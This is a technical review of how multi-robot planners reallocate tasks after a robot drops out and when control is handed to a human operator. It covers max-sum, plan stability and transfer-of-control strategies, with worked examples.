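# Human oversight and handover of control when robots drop out of a planned mission

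## Robot drop-outs, suggested plans and the operator's role

When several robots share a mission, planning software (the planner) usually decides which robot does which task, in what order and by what route. A person, the operator, is responsible for the mission as a whole. A drop-out is the loss of a robot during the mission, for example because its battery runs flat, its radio link fails, or someone recalls it when the wind picks up. The planner can often reallocate the lost robot's tasks to the remaining robots within seconds, but deciding what the operator should do with the new plan is harder. A handover passes a decision, or direct control of a robot, from software to a person, and a hand-back returns it. Both take time and attention, and people can make mistakes in either.

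*A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, by Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues, simulated a disaster search in which two people sat side by side and directed six drones. One watched the live video and labelled what the drones found. The other used a map to set points for the drones to visit and regions for them to sweep. When one drone dropped out partway through the search, planning software proposed which of the other five should cover its area. The simulation followed workshops with Hampshire Fire and Rescue and the response organisation Rescue Global.

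Both people supervise the machines rather than fly them. Under this arrangement, called supervisory control, people set the tasks, watch, and occasionally step in, while software keeps each machine on course. The person at the map marks out a region, and two drones sweep it without further instruction.

### From the lost drone to the new plan

Someone or something has to notice when a robot drops out. This is easy in the simulation, because one software module continuously monitors every drone and task. It is harder with real robots. In *MOSAIC*, Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026) ran a team of walking and wheeled robots under one operator in a Swiss quarry, as a rehearsal for prospecting on the Moon. Their records listed the wheeled robot as "planning" for 80.8% of the mission when it was actually carrying out tasks, probably because its control software never received a confirmation.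 A working robot can therefore appear idle, and presumably an idle one can appear to be working.

Next, the old plan has to fail a check. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority sharing in human-robot systems*, describe this check for one robot and one operator, and it also applies to six drones. They turn the plan into a graph in which each item points to whatever it needs. For example, searching the eastern block needs a drone, and the drone needs energy and a known position. If an item is lost while the plan still uses it, the graph becomes inconsistent, and everything that depends on that item is affected too. The inconsistency triggers a request for a new plan that keeps the existing goals and works around whatever nobody can change.

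The planner then reallocates the tasks. In the drone system, the drones and a base station do this by exchanging messages until they reach a new division of the work. Ramchurn and colleagues chose to hand control to people, who check the plan, modify it if necessary and put it into effect, rather than let the drones fly it at once. They consider this step crucial if people are to trust the planner. The operator looks at the proposed allocation on the map and the expected completion times beside it, reassigns a drone if something looks wrong, and then orders the five drones to carry on with the new plan.

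Sometimes no other robot can take over the task of one that drops out. During the quarry campaign, water damage disabled Dodo, the scout robot whose software picked out interesting rocks. The team kept going, but the operator had to mark the rocks by hand, on top of making any decisions about the plan.

### Three acts that people call taking back control

The operator's lightest role is to accept or reject a whole plan. The software decides which drone goes where and flies the drones once the plan takes effect. Under approval before execution, a suggested plan takes effect only after the operator accepts it, while under a veto it takes effect unless she stops it in time. The difference matters when she is busy. If she has turned from the map to help with a blurred figure on the video, a plan that needs her approval leaves the lost drone's area unsearched until she turns back. Under a veto,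 another drone is already on its way there, possibly into weather she would have kept it out of.

Changing part of a plan takes more judgement, though the software still does most of the planning. Suppose the planner sends drone A to point X, B to Y and C to Z, but the operator wants A at Y. In the system of Ramchurn and colleagues, she clicks on A and then on Y. This deletes every other option for A, and the planner solves the problem again with that choice fixed, so B and C get new tasks that she did not pick. Other systems let the operator change the plan less directly. *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), whose simulations include one with 80 robots, accepts four kinds of request: adding a mission, cancelling one, changing its deadline or priority, and assigning particular robots to it. A request to raise one mission's priority may move a dozen robots that the operator never named.

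An operator may also steer one robot by hand, for example to fly a drone in for a closer look or bring a damaged one home by a safe route. The drone then does little on its own beyond holding its altitude and speed. Oberacker and colleagues call this the driver level, at which a safety function may stop the robot from walking into a rock but does not start any movement. The planner can continue to direct the other robots in the meantime. In the quarry, the robot Spot, whose autonomous software would not run at first, needed manual control for 17.0% of the mission, and another scout needed it for 0.1%. Because steering demands continuous input, Wang and colleagues warn that falling back on it scales poorly as a fleet grows.

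Jiang and Arkin, in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish these acts by dividing a mission into setting goals, planning and execution, and asking who may take over each. Approving or editing a plan is part of planning, changing a priority is part of setting goals, and steering is part of execution. An operator can control one of these parts and leave the others to software. Jiang and Arkin call a team "mixed-initiative" only if each side may seize control from the other. The drone system does not qualify, because its planner never overrides a person. Most researchers use the term more loosely, and here mixed-initiative planning means only that both the software and the operator can propose and change parts of the plan.

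### Why involve a person at all

A planner optimises the factors its designers specified. In the drone system, these are travel time, the priority of each task and how well a drone suits it. Ramchurn and colleagues give an example of what this leaves out. The planner may send a drone from the east to a task in the west because it is available and close enough, while the operators would prefer one from the south, whose camera would pass over ground they care about on the way. If the priority settings are coarse, the planner also cannot distinguish between two tasks that a commander could easily rank. During the mission, the weather may worsen, or a report from the ground may make earlier priorities useless. The literature calls such plans brittle. Wang and colleagues go further and state that no universal metric reliably predicts whether a plan will stay sound once execution begins, though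 they offer this as a premise and did not test it.

The operator's changes may not improve the plan. An edit of the kind just described removes some of the planner's options, so the edited plan cannot score higher, by the planner's own measure, than the best plan available before. If the planner only approximates, it may have missed that plan, and an edit could then raise the score, but only by luck. The edit helps when the operator knows something that the score leaves out and the benefit of using that knowledge outweighs the delay. Much of the dispute about human oversight of reallocation is about how often both conditions hold.

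Operators may not take over reliably. Jiang and Arkin note that disaster responders are tired and stressed, may go days without sleep, and make more errors because of it. They also consider the handoff itself a weak point, based largely on evidence from hospitals and other human teams. Mercier and colleagues argue that designers often neglect the operator's fallibility. In their experiment, fourteen people each steered a ground robot by remote control to identify a target. At the busiest moment, the experimenters simulated a failing battery, and the robot began to return to base. The battery icon went from green to orange, the mode display blinked and changed, and the words "Return to base" appeared. Ten of the fourteen kept trying to identify the target. The other four took between 6 and 35 seconds to work out what was happening. The experimenters chose the moment to be as distracting as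 possible, so the result does not estimate how often operators miss such signals in ordinary work, but it does show that someone absorbed in steering can miss three signals on a screen.

### What checking asks of the operator

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argue in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes what people do rather than simply taking work away. The map operator, for example, no longer works out routes herself but has to judge the planner's routes.

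Workload is the mental effort that this demands. Researchers often measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. People rate mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, effort and frustration, and a weighted average gives the score. In the drone study each operator filled it in after every run of up to ten minutes, so researchers cannot separate out the workload in the half-minute after a drone was lost. Some papers use "workload" to mean utilisation, the share of time in which a person is busy. Oberacker and colleagues, for example, report an "operator workload" of 78.2%, which is the sum of the shares of time their operator spent monitoring (27.3%), steering (31.4%) and troubleshooting (19.5%). Utilisation does not show how demanding or stressful the operator finds the work.

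Situation awareness is knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. *Situational Awareness*, from the engineering association IEEE, follows the researcher Mica Endsley in dividing it into perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and projecting their future state. For the map operator, this would be seeing that a drone's icon has disappeared, realising that the eastern block is now unsearched, and foreseeing that sending a replacement will leave the south thinly covered. An operator can perceive something without understanding it. In the battery experiment, seven of the ten people who never understood the problem had looked at one or more of the warnings.

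Operators' awareness can improve without an increase in workload. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) found that touch signals improved overall awareness among people monitoring autonomous ground and air vehicles, compared with a purely visual display, and did not add to their workload. Participants rated their own awareness, which is a limitation because people may not know what they have missed.

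Trust differs from reliance, which is behaviour. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, roughly a person's expectation that the automation will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. The map operator may distrust a suggested plan but accept it because she has no time to make another, in which case counting acceptances measures reliance and reveals little about trust. Another much-cited definition treats trust as an intention. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, connects the attitude to the intention by proposing that a person weighs the attitude against the perceived risk. An operator might therefore accept a route over open fields but refuse one beside power lines, even with the same confidence in the planner.

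Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. For example, the planner picks the nearest drone, whose battery is too low for the trip, and the operator clicks "execute" even though the battery level is on the screen. Ramchurn and colleagues, citing earlier work on planning aids, expect something like this unless operators understand the algorithm's limits. Lee and See describe a severe case in which the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. They also describe the opposite failure, in which paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit. A high acceptance rate does not prove bias, because accepting good plans is correct.

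### The commander and the pilot

Emergency services divide the operator's work, described so far as one person's job, between different roles. In the British terms that Ramchurn and colleagues use, a tactical commander ("Silver") decides which areas the drones should search. Both people in the drone case have this role. A pilot ("Bronze") watches the physical state of one or a few drones and sometimes takes the controls.

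The commander and the pilot can each disrupt the other's work for good reasons. The commander may ask for a drone to hover over a collapsed building while the pilot, who can feel the wind rising, brings it home. The pilot is taking ordinary care, but the commander's map shows a drop-out and the planner starts again. Ramchurn and colleagues worry that commanders will have to revise plans continually, and that drones which replan in flight will add to the confusion. However, their experiment had no live pilots and represented a pilot's refusal as the random loss of a drone, so it could not show disagreements between the two roles.

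Mercier and colleagues' framework can describe such a conflict, although they designed it for a person and a robot. An agent may have access to a resource, may also have the right to take it from the other agent, or may have a guarantee that the other cannot take it back. If the commander and pilot can each take the drone from the other, control may pass back and forth indefinitely. If neither can, one has to wait until the other releases it. Giving the pilot the guarantee whenever the drone's safety is at stake would resolve the conflict, but the commander's plan could then lose a drone at any moment. With more people, the team must also decide who should handle a failure. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) proposes assigning each failure to a person by skill, past success and current workload.

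### Kinds of evidence

The evidence comes from several kinds of sources. Designers can use formal models to work out the effects of how long operators take and how many errors they make, but those numbers have to come from elsewhere. Laboratory experiments, usually with students and simulated robots, can show whether a rule or display changes what people do. Trials with physical robots show whether an arrangement still works with mud and bad radio links, but teams run few of them, so they seldom isolate a cause. Only incident reports and practitioners' accounts show what goes wrong in real service, and they cannot give a failure rate because they rarely mention missions where nothing went wrong.

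## How planning software reallocates a lost robot's tasks

After a robot drops out, the planner solves an optimisation problem by searching for the best-scoring way to match the remaining robots to the unfinished tasks. The operator then has to check the resulting plan. In the drone system of Ramchurn and colleagues, each task has a utility, a single number that combines travel time with the other factors named earlier, and the best plan has the highest sum of utilities.

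The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of robots and tasks. If each drone takes one task, six drones can divide six tasks in 720 ways, and ten drones can divide ten tasks in about 3.6 million. If each robot gets a list of tasks to visit in order, there are far more possible plans, and no known method finds the best one quickly in every large case. Planning software therefore often uses a good plan that it can find quickly.

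A small invented example is enough to follow the method. Drones A, B and D are working on tasks X, Y and Z, and drone C waits in reserve. D fails while it is doing Z. The remaining drones would need these travel times, in minutes:

| Drone | to X | to Y | to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 4 |

With one drone per task, there are six possible plans. In the best plan, A flies to X, B to Y and C to Z, for a total flying time of 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 minutes. The next best plan takes 13 minutes.

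### Max-sum, step by step

Ramchurn and colleagues use an algorithm called max-sum, which works without listing the complete plans. It uses a graph with one node for each drone and one for each task, and a line from each drone to every task it could do. Each drone *i* has a set of options $D_i$, here X, Y and Z, and $x_i$ is the option it takes. Messages pass along the lines in both directions. Each message holds one number per option, which estimates how well the rest of the plan could turn out if the drone took that option.

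The message from task *j* to drone *i* is

$$r_{j \to i}(x_i) = \max_{\mathbf{x}_j \setminus x_i} \Big[ U_j(\mathbf{x}_j) + \sum_{k \in N(j) \setminus i} q_{k \to j}(x_k) \Big]$$

where $U_j$ is the task's utility, $N(j)$ is the set of drones that have a line to the task, and $\mathbf{x}_j$ is one combination of those drones' choices. For each option of drone *i*, the formula goes through every combination of the other drones' choices and keeps the best total.

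In the example, a task's utility is minus the travel time of the drone that serves it, and each task must get exactly one drone. In the first round the drones have not sent any messages, so the *q* terms are zero. Task Y's message to A is then −4 for option Y, because A needs four minutes to get there, and −3 for options X and Z, because B could reach Y in three.

The message from drone *i* back to task *j* is

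$$q_{i \to j}(x_i) = \alpha_{i \to j} + \sum_{k \in M(i) \setminus j} r_{k \to i}(x_i)$$

where $M(i)$ is the set of tasks that have a line to the drone. The drone adds up the messages from all its other tasks and passes on the sum. It leaves out the message from task *j* itself, which would otherwise come straight back to where it started. The constant $\alpha_{i \to j}$ shifts the numbers so that they add up to zero across the drone's options, which keeps them from growing round after round.

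To choose a task, each drone adds up all the messages it has received and takes the option with the highest sum:

$$x_i^* = \arg\max_{x_i \in D_i} \sum_{j \in M(i)} r_{j \to i}(x_i)$$

After one round, A's sums are −9 for X, −13 for Y and −15 for Z, so A takes X. The same calculation sends B to Y and C to Z, which is the best plan. However, A's −15 for Z is wrong because it assumes that B serves both X and Y. The best real plan with A at Z takes 16 minutes. From the second round on, the drones' own messages include information about such clashes.

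Ramchurn and colleagues split the computing between the drones, which only do additions, and a base station, which computes the tasks' messages. Computing a task's messages takes much longer because the number of combinations of drones' choices grows exponentially with the number of drones that could do the task. If six drones could do it and each has ten options, the station must check 100,000 combinations of the other five drones' choices for every option of the sixth. The size of the fleet matters less, so max-sum can handle many drones as long as each task has only a few candidates.

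When D fails, the software deletes D's node and its lines, and the other nodes keep exchanging messages until they reach a new solution. While D was working on Z, the message from Z to C was 0 if C stayed away and −4 if it came. With D gone, B is the nearest alternative, so the message is now −6 if C stays away and still −4 if it comes. C therefore leaves the reserve and flies to Z. Messages that did not depend on D still hold, so the software does not have to start again from an empty plan. Similarly, when a new task appears, the software adds a node, and messages spread out from it.

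### When the answer is only approximate

Max-sum is guaranteed to find the best plan only if the graph has no loops. The graph in the example has several, such as A to X to B to Y and back to A. A number sent around a loop can return to the node that sent it, which then counts it again as new information. Max-sum still gets the right answer in the four-drone example, but it may not in a larger one.

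In *Bounded Approximate Decentralised Coordination via the Max-Sum Algorithm*, Rogers, Farinelli and colleagues (2010) remove the loops first. They cut the lines that matter least to the quality of the plan until the graph is a tree, then run max-sum on the tree. The method also gives a guaranteed limit on how far the result can be from the best plan. In an earlier test on artificial problems, *Bounded Approximate Decentralised Coordination using the Max-Sum Algorithm* (Farinelli, Rogers and Jennings, 2009), the solutions typically reached at least 95% of the best possible value. The guarantee was looser, typically allowing for a best plan worth up to 1.23 times as much as the one found. A 2011 version by Farinelli and colleagues reports a guarantee of within 2% for mobile sensors that measure things like temperature or gas concentration. The figure seems to depend a great deal on the problem,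 and none of these tests involved a robot dropping out.

*Deploying the Max-Sum Algorithm for Coordination and Task Allocation* (Delle Fave, Rogers and colleagues, 2012) also describes running max-sum on two real hexacopters that collected live aerial images. This shows the method can work outside a simulator, but two aircraft make a very small allocation problem.

### How a correction becomes a constraint

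Basic max-sum doesn't account for an operator's wishes, so Ramchurn and colleagues added the correction described earlier, which lets the operator fix one drone's task. To assign drone *i* to task *j*, the software sets $D_i = \{j\}$ and deletes every line from that drone except the one to *j*. It then restarts the messages on the smaller graph. If the task needs two drones, as a region search does in their system, max-sum chooses the second one given the operator's choice of the first.

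Suppose the operator wants A at Y, perhaps because A has the better camera. The set $D_A$ shrinks to {Y}, and two plans remain. One sends B to X and C to Z, for 4 + 5 + 4 = 13 minutes. The other sends B to Z and C to X, for 16. The planner picks the 13-minute plan, so the correction adds four minutes of flying time. It also moves B, which the operator did not ask for. B had to leave Y because Y takes only one drone, but the planner chose B's next task. This change is easy to see on a map with three tasks, but with thirty, an operator who is watching A could well miss it.

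How much a correction worsens the plan also depends on what the planner measures. The operator's plan adds four minutes to the total flying time but delays the last drone's arrival by only one minute, from four minutes to five. An operator who sees "+4 minutes" on the screen may give up a correction that would barely have delayed the search.

The constraint is strict and does not record her reason. If the wind changes and A now needs twenty minutes to reach Y, $D_A$ is still {Y}, and the planner will build every new plan around that choice until she releases it. Part of the laboratory experiment described later examined how operators reacted to plans of this kind.

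### Central replanning, local repair and a hybrid

A central planner gathers the state of every robot and computes a new plan for all the unfinished tasks. It can swap tasks between healthy robots, which tends to give better plans. However, the robots may stand idle while they wait, and a robot without radio contact never receives the new plan. In local repair, the robots near the failure divide only the lost robot's tasks among themselves. This takes less computing and leaves the other assignments unchanged, but it can miss a better arrangement of the whole mission. Max-sum may change any drone's task, as a central planner can, but it spreads the computing across the drones.

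*GLocal* (Frasheri, Miloradović and colleagues) combines the two approaches. After a failure, the robots first try to negotiate who will take the lost tasks. If any of those tasks remains unassigned, they call a central planner, which reallocates all unfinished tasks in the mission.

The negotiation works like an auction. A robot that has detected the failure broadcasts a request for each lost task. Robots with the right equipment reply with 1/*d*, where *d* is the distance from the lost task to the robot or to the nearest task already on its list, whichever is shorter. The highest reply wins. For example, a robot with a listed task ten metres from the lost one replies 0.1 and beats an idle robot twenty metres away, which replies 0.05. The formula leaves out how many tasks a robot already has, so a robot can win even if it has fifteen left to do. This fits poorly with the system's stated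 aim of finishing the whole mission as early as possible.

The central planner in GLocal is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of candidate plans, randomly moves or swaps tasks in them, and carries the best plans over to the next round. It is not guaranteed to find the best plan, but its designers chose it because it finds a reasonable one quickly.

Frasheri and colleagues first compared the hybrid with the central planner alone, using ten simulated robots, 50 to 150 tasks and up to three failures. They ran each combination thirty times. The hybrid's median mission was shorter in every combination that included a failure, and negotiation alone was enough to handle the loss in 67% to 88% of cases.

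The simulation favoured the hybrid, though, because its clock kept running while the robots waited for the central planner but stopped while they negotiated. Real robots would spend time on both. Readers cannot tell from the published results how much of the hybrid's lead comes from the stopped clock.

In a later version of the study, Frasheri and colleagues added a third method, negotiation without a central planner, and tested up to seven failures. They also limited the robots' radio range to 100 metres in an area 200 metres square. With one or two failures, the central planner now gave the shortest missions, because its better plans made up for the time spent waiting. With more failures, the hybrid did better, and at seven failures with 100 or 150 tasks the central planner was the slowest of the three. The hybrid called the central planner between 1 and 3.5 times per mission on average.

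The two versions give different results for small numbers of failures, since the hybrid did best after a single failure in the first one. The radio range, the settings of the genetic algorithm and the way robots detected a failure all changed between versions, so the cause is unclear. The more cautious reading is that repeated central replanning becomes burdensome when many robots fail. It is still an open question which method is best when one robot out of ten is lost, the case an operator will meet most often.

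Both versions also simplify failure by assuming that a robot either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. In the later version, robots discover a loss when they try to exchange updates with the failed robot, or when a timer runs out. If the lost robot had finished a task but not reported it, another robot repeats it. An operator who had watched the video from that task could have cancelled the repeat, but the simulations had no operator.

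After most drop-outs, a person who approves the hybrid's plans would have to review only who takes over the lost robot's tasks. In the remaining 12% to 33% of cases, according to the first version's figures, she would have to review a new plan for the entire team.

### Few changes or a better score

A central replan does not consider how much of the old plan it discards. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) argue in *Plan stability* that it should. They call a new plan stable if it stays close to the old one. In their experiments, repairing the existing plan kept more of it than planning again from scratch, and could also take less computation.

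Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, give the measure that Fox and colleagues used. The distance between an old plan π and a new plan π′ is

$$D(\pi, \pi') = |\pi \setminus \pi'| + |\pi' \setminus \pi|$$

which is the number of actions that disappear plus the number that are new. Treat each assignment in the four-drone example as one action. The old plan was A to X, B to Y and D to Z. The planner's suggestion removes "D to Z" and adds "C to Z", so its distance is 2. The operator's corrected plan, with A at Y and B at X, has a distance of 6, because no assignment survives.

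In this example, the most stable plan is also the fastest. If a headwind raised C's time to Z from 4 minutes to 11, leaving A and B alone would take 2 + 3 + 11 = 16 minutes. The fastest plan would instead send B to Z and C to Y, taking 13 minutes at a distance of 4. This would save three minutes of flying but give the operator one more moved drone to check. If all three drones hover while she checks, each extra minute adds three minutes of flying, so one extra minute would cancel the saving.

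Saetti and Scala argue that stability matters for oversight. If people have already put considerable effort into validating a plan, a stable repair preserves most of that work and reduces the mental load on the people watching. The argument is plausible, and the 2006 paper also argues for stability, but Saetti and Scala tested only software and did not ask anyone to check a plan.

Saetti and Scala tested whether a planner can find the closest possible plan in reasonable time. They rewrite the problem so that each new or abandoned action adds a penalty of one, while reusing an old action adds none. Any planner that minimises the total penalty will then find the plan closest to the original. With a simple search method, this solved 189 of 318 test problems within the limits on time and memory, against 118 for planning from scratch. With Delfi1, the winner of a 2018 planning competition, planning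 from scratch did slightly better, solving 243 against 229, so repair is not always easier. Saetti and Scala acknowledge that reusing a plan is extremely hard to compute in the worst case. The disruptions in these tests were one, two or five random actions, so the results do not show what happens when a robot disappears.

The distance is also only a rough guide to how much effort it takes to check a new plan. It ignores the order of actions, so reordering the same actions gives a distance of zero, even if the most urgent task now comes last. It also counts all changes equally, although one drone sent along a power line may take longer to check than five that swap places over empty fields. A planner that minimised the distance might therefore give the operator less to read without making a dangerous change easier to find.

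A designer could make plans more stable by adding a penalty of a few minutes to the score for every robot the planner moves. In the headwind example, any penalty above three minutes would leave B where it was. Someone has to set that penalty, and this report later describes experiments in which operators change a planner's objectives.

### Planners of 2025 and 2026

Recent planners are very fast. The method in *Dynamic real-time multi-UAV cooperative mission planning method under multiple constraints* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reassigns the tasks of a damaged fixed-wing drone and plans paths with curves that such an aircraft can fly. In simulation, one round of planning took about 0.0003 seconds. The paths were 9.57% longer than those from simulated annealing, a search by repeated random changes that took tens of thousands of times as long or more. The simulations left out obstacles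 and dangerous areas and assumed that fuel never ran short.

Such speed is useful if the drones fly the new plan at once, but if a person must approve it first, the time that person takes matters far more. In the battery experiment by Mercier and colleagues, the quickest participant to work out what had happened took about six seconds, 20,000 times as long as this planner takes. A slower planner would then often be better if it shortened the routes by several percent.

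*Low-Altitude Agentic Networks* (Chong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to keep most of the plan intact. The plan lists the ability each step needs, such as tracking a target, and the software assigns a particular drone only when the step is ready to begin. If that drone can no longer do the job, the software looks for another radio route, a relay, a better position or another able drone. It uses a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to repair the plan only if all of these fail.

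They tested this in a simulation in which a building blocked the drone that was tracking a target. The new method's median recovery time was 4.89 seconds, against 9.10 for central replanning, and both methods completed every mission. An auction among the drones succeeded in 92% of missions and a fixed list of backups in 82%. In another experiment, the four methods performed about equally on simple missions. On the most complex missions, where the steps depended closely on each other and disruptions kept recurring, the new method succeeded in 66% of cases, against 55% for the best alternative. The average completion time fell only from about 236 seconds to 224, so the gain was mainly in missions completed.

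Other systems use a language model from the start. In *FLEET* (2025), the model breaks the mission into tasks and estimates how well each robot suits each one. A conventional optimiser then makes the schedule, and events during the mission can trigger a new schedule. This helps oversight because the optimiser enforces the order of tasks whatever the language model writes. In *RobotFleet* (2025), a robot tries a failed task up to three times before it replans, and it can ask the central planner for a new plan. The operator may therefore learn of a problem only after several failed attempts.

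*LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025) presents CoMuRoS, in which robots report interruptions to a language model that then reassigns the tasks. The paper acknowledges that this approach gives up strict guarantees in exchange for adaptability. *Multi-Robot Task Planning for Multi-Object Retrieval Tasks with Distributed On-Site Knowledge* (2025) lists reallocation after a failure as future work. Its planner is eventually meant to ask a person for confirmation when the language model's confidence is low.

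Language models can also make mistakes that a conventional optimiser would not. In *UAV-SwarmAgent*, Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built that turns one sentence from an operator into routes for up to five drones. In an early prototype, one model silently rescaled the coordinates, which shifted every route. They then moved the geometry into fixed code that the model can call but not rewrite. The current system also shows the planned points on a map before the drones leave, so the operator has a chance to catch such errors.

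In simulation, the system found the incident in 244 of 255 missions. Sautenkov and colleagues also fitted a formula for the flight time with *N* drones, 332 + 174/*N* seconds. By this formula, a mission with four drones takes about nine seconds longer than one with five, because the drones spend most of the time flying out and back. Losing a drone halfway through would add more time, because another drone would have to cover ground that the lost one had already been near. Sautenkov and colleagues did not simulate such losses, and their model does not include batteries or wind, which could cause them.

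Few papers on these planners include evidence about the people who would supervise them. Liu, Chong, Frasheri and their colleagues ran simulations without operators, and Sautenkov and colleagues state that all their claims about operators are hypotheses. *FLEET* includes trials with two Spot robots, but these measured whether the robots keep out of each other's way and how long they stand idle. *RobotFleet* also reports idle time. Neither measure shows whether an operator would catch a bad reallocation. One language-model system, described in the later section on physical robots, asks people for help. The work by Ramchurn and colleagues is more directly relevant, because they had operators check and change a planner's suggestions after a drone was lost. Sautenkov and colleagues plan to compare one-sentence commands with plotting routes by hand, measuring planning time, workload and error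 detection. Unless they add drop-outs, the study will cover only the plan made before take-off, not its replacement in flight.

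## Models of when to hand over control and how many robots one person can serve

After a drop-out, the new plan can take effect at once or wait for the operator. The usual rule for choosing compares two averages: ask the operator if the expected gain from her judgement is larger than the expected cost of the delay and of her own mistakes. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, credit the basic rule to a 1999 paper by Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel. Asking pays if

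$$Q_H - Q_A > c\,t$$

where $Q_A$ is the average value of the planner's own plan, $Q_H$ is the average value of the plan after the operator has checked it, $c$ is the cost of waiting per second, and $t$ is the number of seconds until she decides.

Suppose the automatic plan is worth 80 points and a plan checked by the operator is worth 95, where points could stand for hectares searched or anything else the commander values. If the mission loses 0.5 points for each second of waiting, a check is worthwhile only if it takes less than 30 seconds, since by then the delay has cancelled the 15-point gain. If the surviving robots keep working during the check, the loss might be only 0.1 points a second, which gives the operator 150 seconds.

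Even with the same operator and plan, a designer can choose what robots do while they wait for a command, and that choice can affect how well they perform. O'Keeffe, Ward and Villing measured this effect in *Improving Task Performance through High Level Shared Control of Multiple Robots*. Eight people each directed three humanoid robots in ten-minute soccer matches against an autonomous team. In one match, a robot without a command stood still. In the other, software controlled it until the next command arrived, and also took over when the situation had changed so much that the old command no longer made sense. With the software, the average share of possession rose from 35% to 53.5%, and people found the task less mentally demanding and less frustrating. However, only three of the eight won with the software, compared with two without it, and standing still does harm much sooner in a soccer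 match than it would in most searches.

### What the check has to catch

The 80 points are an average, and individual plans can be worth much more or less. Suppose four plans in five are worth 95 and the fifth is worth 20, because it sends a drone into weather that the planner has no data on. An operator who catches and repairs every bad plan raises the average from 80 to 95. If she catches only half of them, the average rises to 87.5, and at 0.5 points a second she has 15 seconds to check a plan instead of 30. If she also lowers one good plan in ten to 60, the limit drops to about nine seconds.

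All of the gain from checking comes from the bad plans. If the software could reliably identify them, it could carry out the others at once. Checking a bad plan would then gain 75 points, which would justify waiting up to 150 seconds even at the higher penalty for waiting. Scerri and colleagues describe two older rules that partly do this. Under one, the software hands over control whenever its uncertainty is high. Under the other, it does so whenever a wrong decision could do serious harm. Neither rule would catch the bad plan in the example unless the software had some information about the weather, because a planner without weather data may compute a high score for its worst plan.

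### Asking with a deadline

The simple rule also treats the operator's response time as known, but she may answer in five seconds or be on the radio for two minutes. Scerri and colleagues therefore use transfer-of-control strategies, which set out in advance what the software does if she doesn't answer. The software asks a person, waits until a deadline, and then decides by itself, asks someone else, or changes the arrangements to allow more time for an answer. They write H(5)A for a strategy that gives the human five minutes and then lets the software decide.

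They developed the idea after simpler methods failed in their own offices. Their Electric Elves were software assistants that rescheduled meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California. At first, an assistant that asked its user a question waited indefinitely for an answer, while other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute time-out, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

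The expected utility of asking a person and taking the decision back at time $T$ is

$$EU = \int_0^T P(t)\,[Q_H(t) - W(t)]\,dt + [Q_A(T) - W(T)]\int_T^\infty P(t)\,dt$$

Here $P(t)$ is the probability density of a reply at time $t$, and $W(t)$ is the total value lost by waiting until then. The first part covers replies before the deadline. It is the value of a reply at each moment minus the loss from waiting, weighted by how likely a reply is at that moment. The second part is the value of the software's own decision at the deadline, times the probability that no reply has come.

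A designer has to estimate how good the person's and the software's decisions are, how likely a reply is at each moment, how many points are lost to delay, and how many a stopgap would lose and save. With the earlier figures, waiting loses 0.5 points a second. Six times in ten the operator is free and answers after 10 seconds. Otherwise she is busy and answers after two minutes. As a stopgap, the planner can send a neighbouring drone to watch the lost area, which loses 3 points but cuts the loss from waiting to 0.1 points a second.

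| Strategy | Operator free | Operator busy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner decides at once | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Ask and wait | 90 | 35 | 68 |
| Ask, then decide after 10 seconds | 90 | 75 | 84 |
| Buy time, then ask and wait | 91 | 80 | 86.6 |

Asking without a deadline is the worst choice, because the long waits lose more points than the operator's checks gain. Asking with a ten-second deadline is better than not asking, because an operator who hasn't answered by then is busy, and waiting longer would lose too many points. Buying time first is better still. Adding a ten-second deadline would then lower the score, because even a busy operator's late answer earns 80 points, compared with 76 for the planner's own decision at the deadline.

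A deadline does not always help. If the operator is equally likely to answer in any given second, the time already spent waiting does not help predict how much longer she will take. If each second of waiting also loses the same number of points, the software should either ask and wait for as long as it takes, or not ask at all. With an average reply time of 20 seconds, asking is worth 85 points, compared with 80 for not asking. With an average of 40 seconds, asking is worth only 75. In general, according to Scerri and colleagues, the software should take the decision back once the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the person's decision and its own.

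In this model, buying time sets the clock back. Postponing a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is about to start returns everyone to the period before the start, when an unanswered question does little harm. This helps only if each second of delay does more harm than the last. If every second does the same harm, setting the clock back gains nothing, so a drone team would need a measure that reduces the harm per second, as in the example. Buying time also helps most when the chance of a prompt reply is moderate, because an operator who is about to answer doesn't need the extra time and one who will never answer won't use it.

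The assistants' users took five minutes on average to reply at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and about two days to decide whether to give a talk. The final version therefore took the user's location into account, and it never postponed a meeting more than three times. Users could also forbid it to act alone in situations they specified, such as the last five minutes before a meeting. Ten people used the assistants heavily between June and December 2000, and the software monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, it made at least half of the postponements by itself.

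The system assumed that any reply was correct, which is reasonable when the question is whether someone will be late for her own meeting. This assumption carries over badly to drones, because an operator who has to judge a plan for five of them can be wrong. $Q_H$ then has to include her errors.

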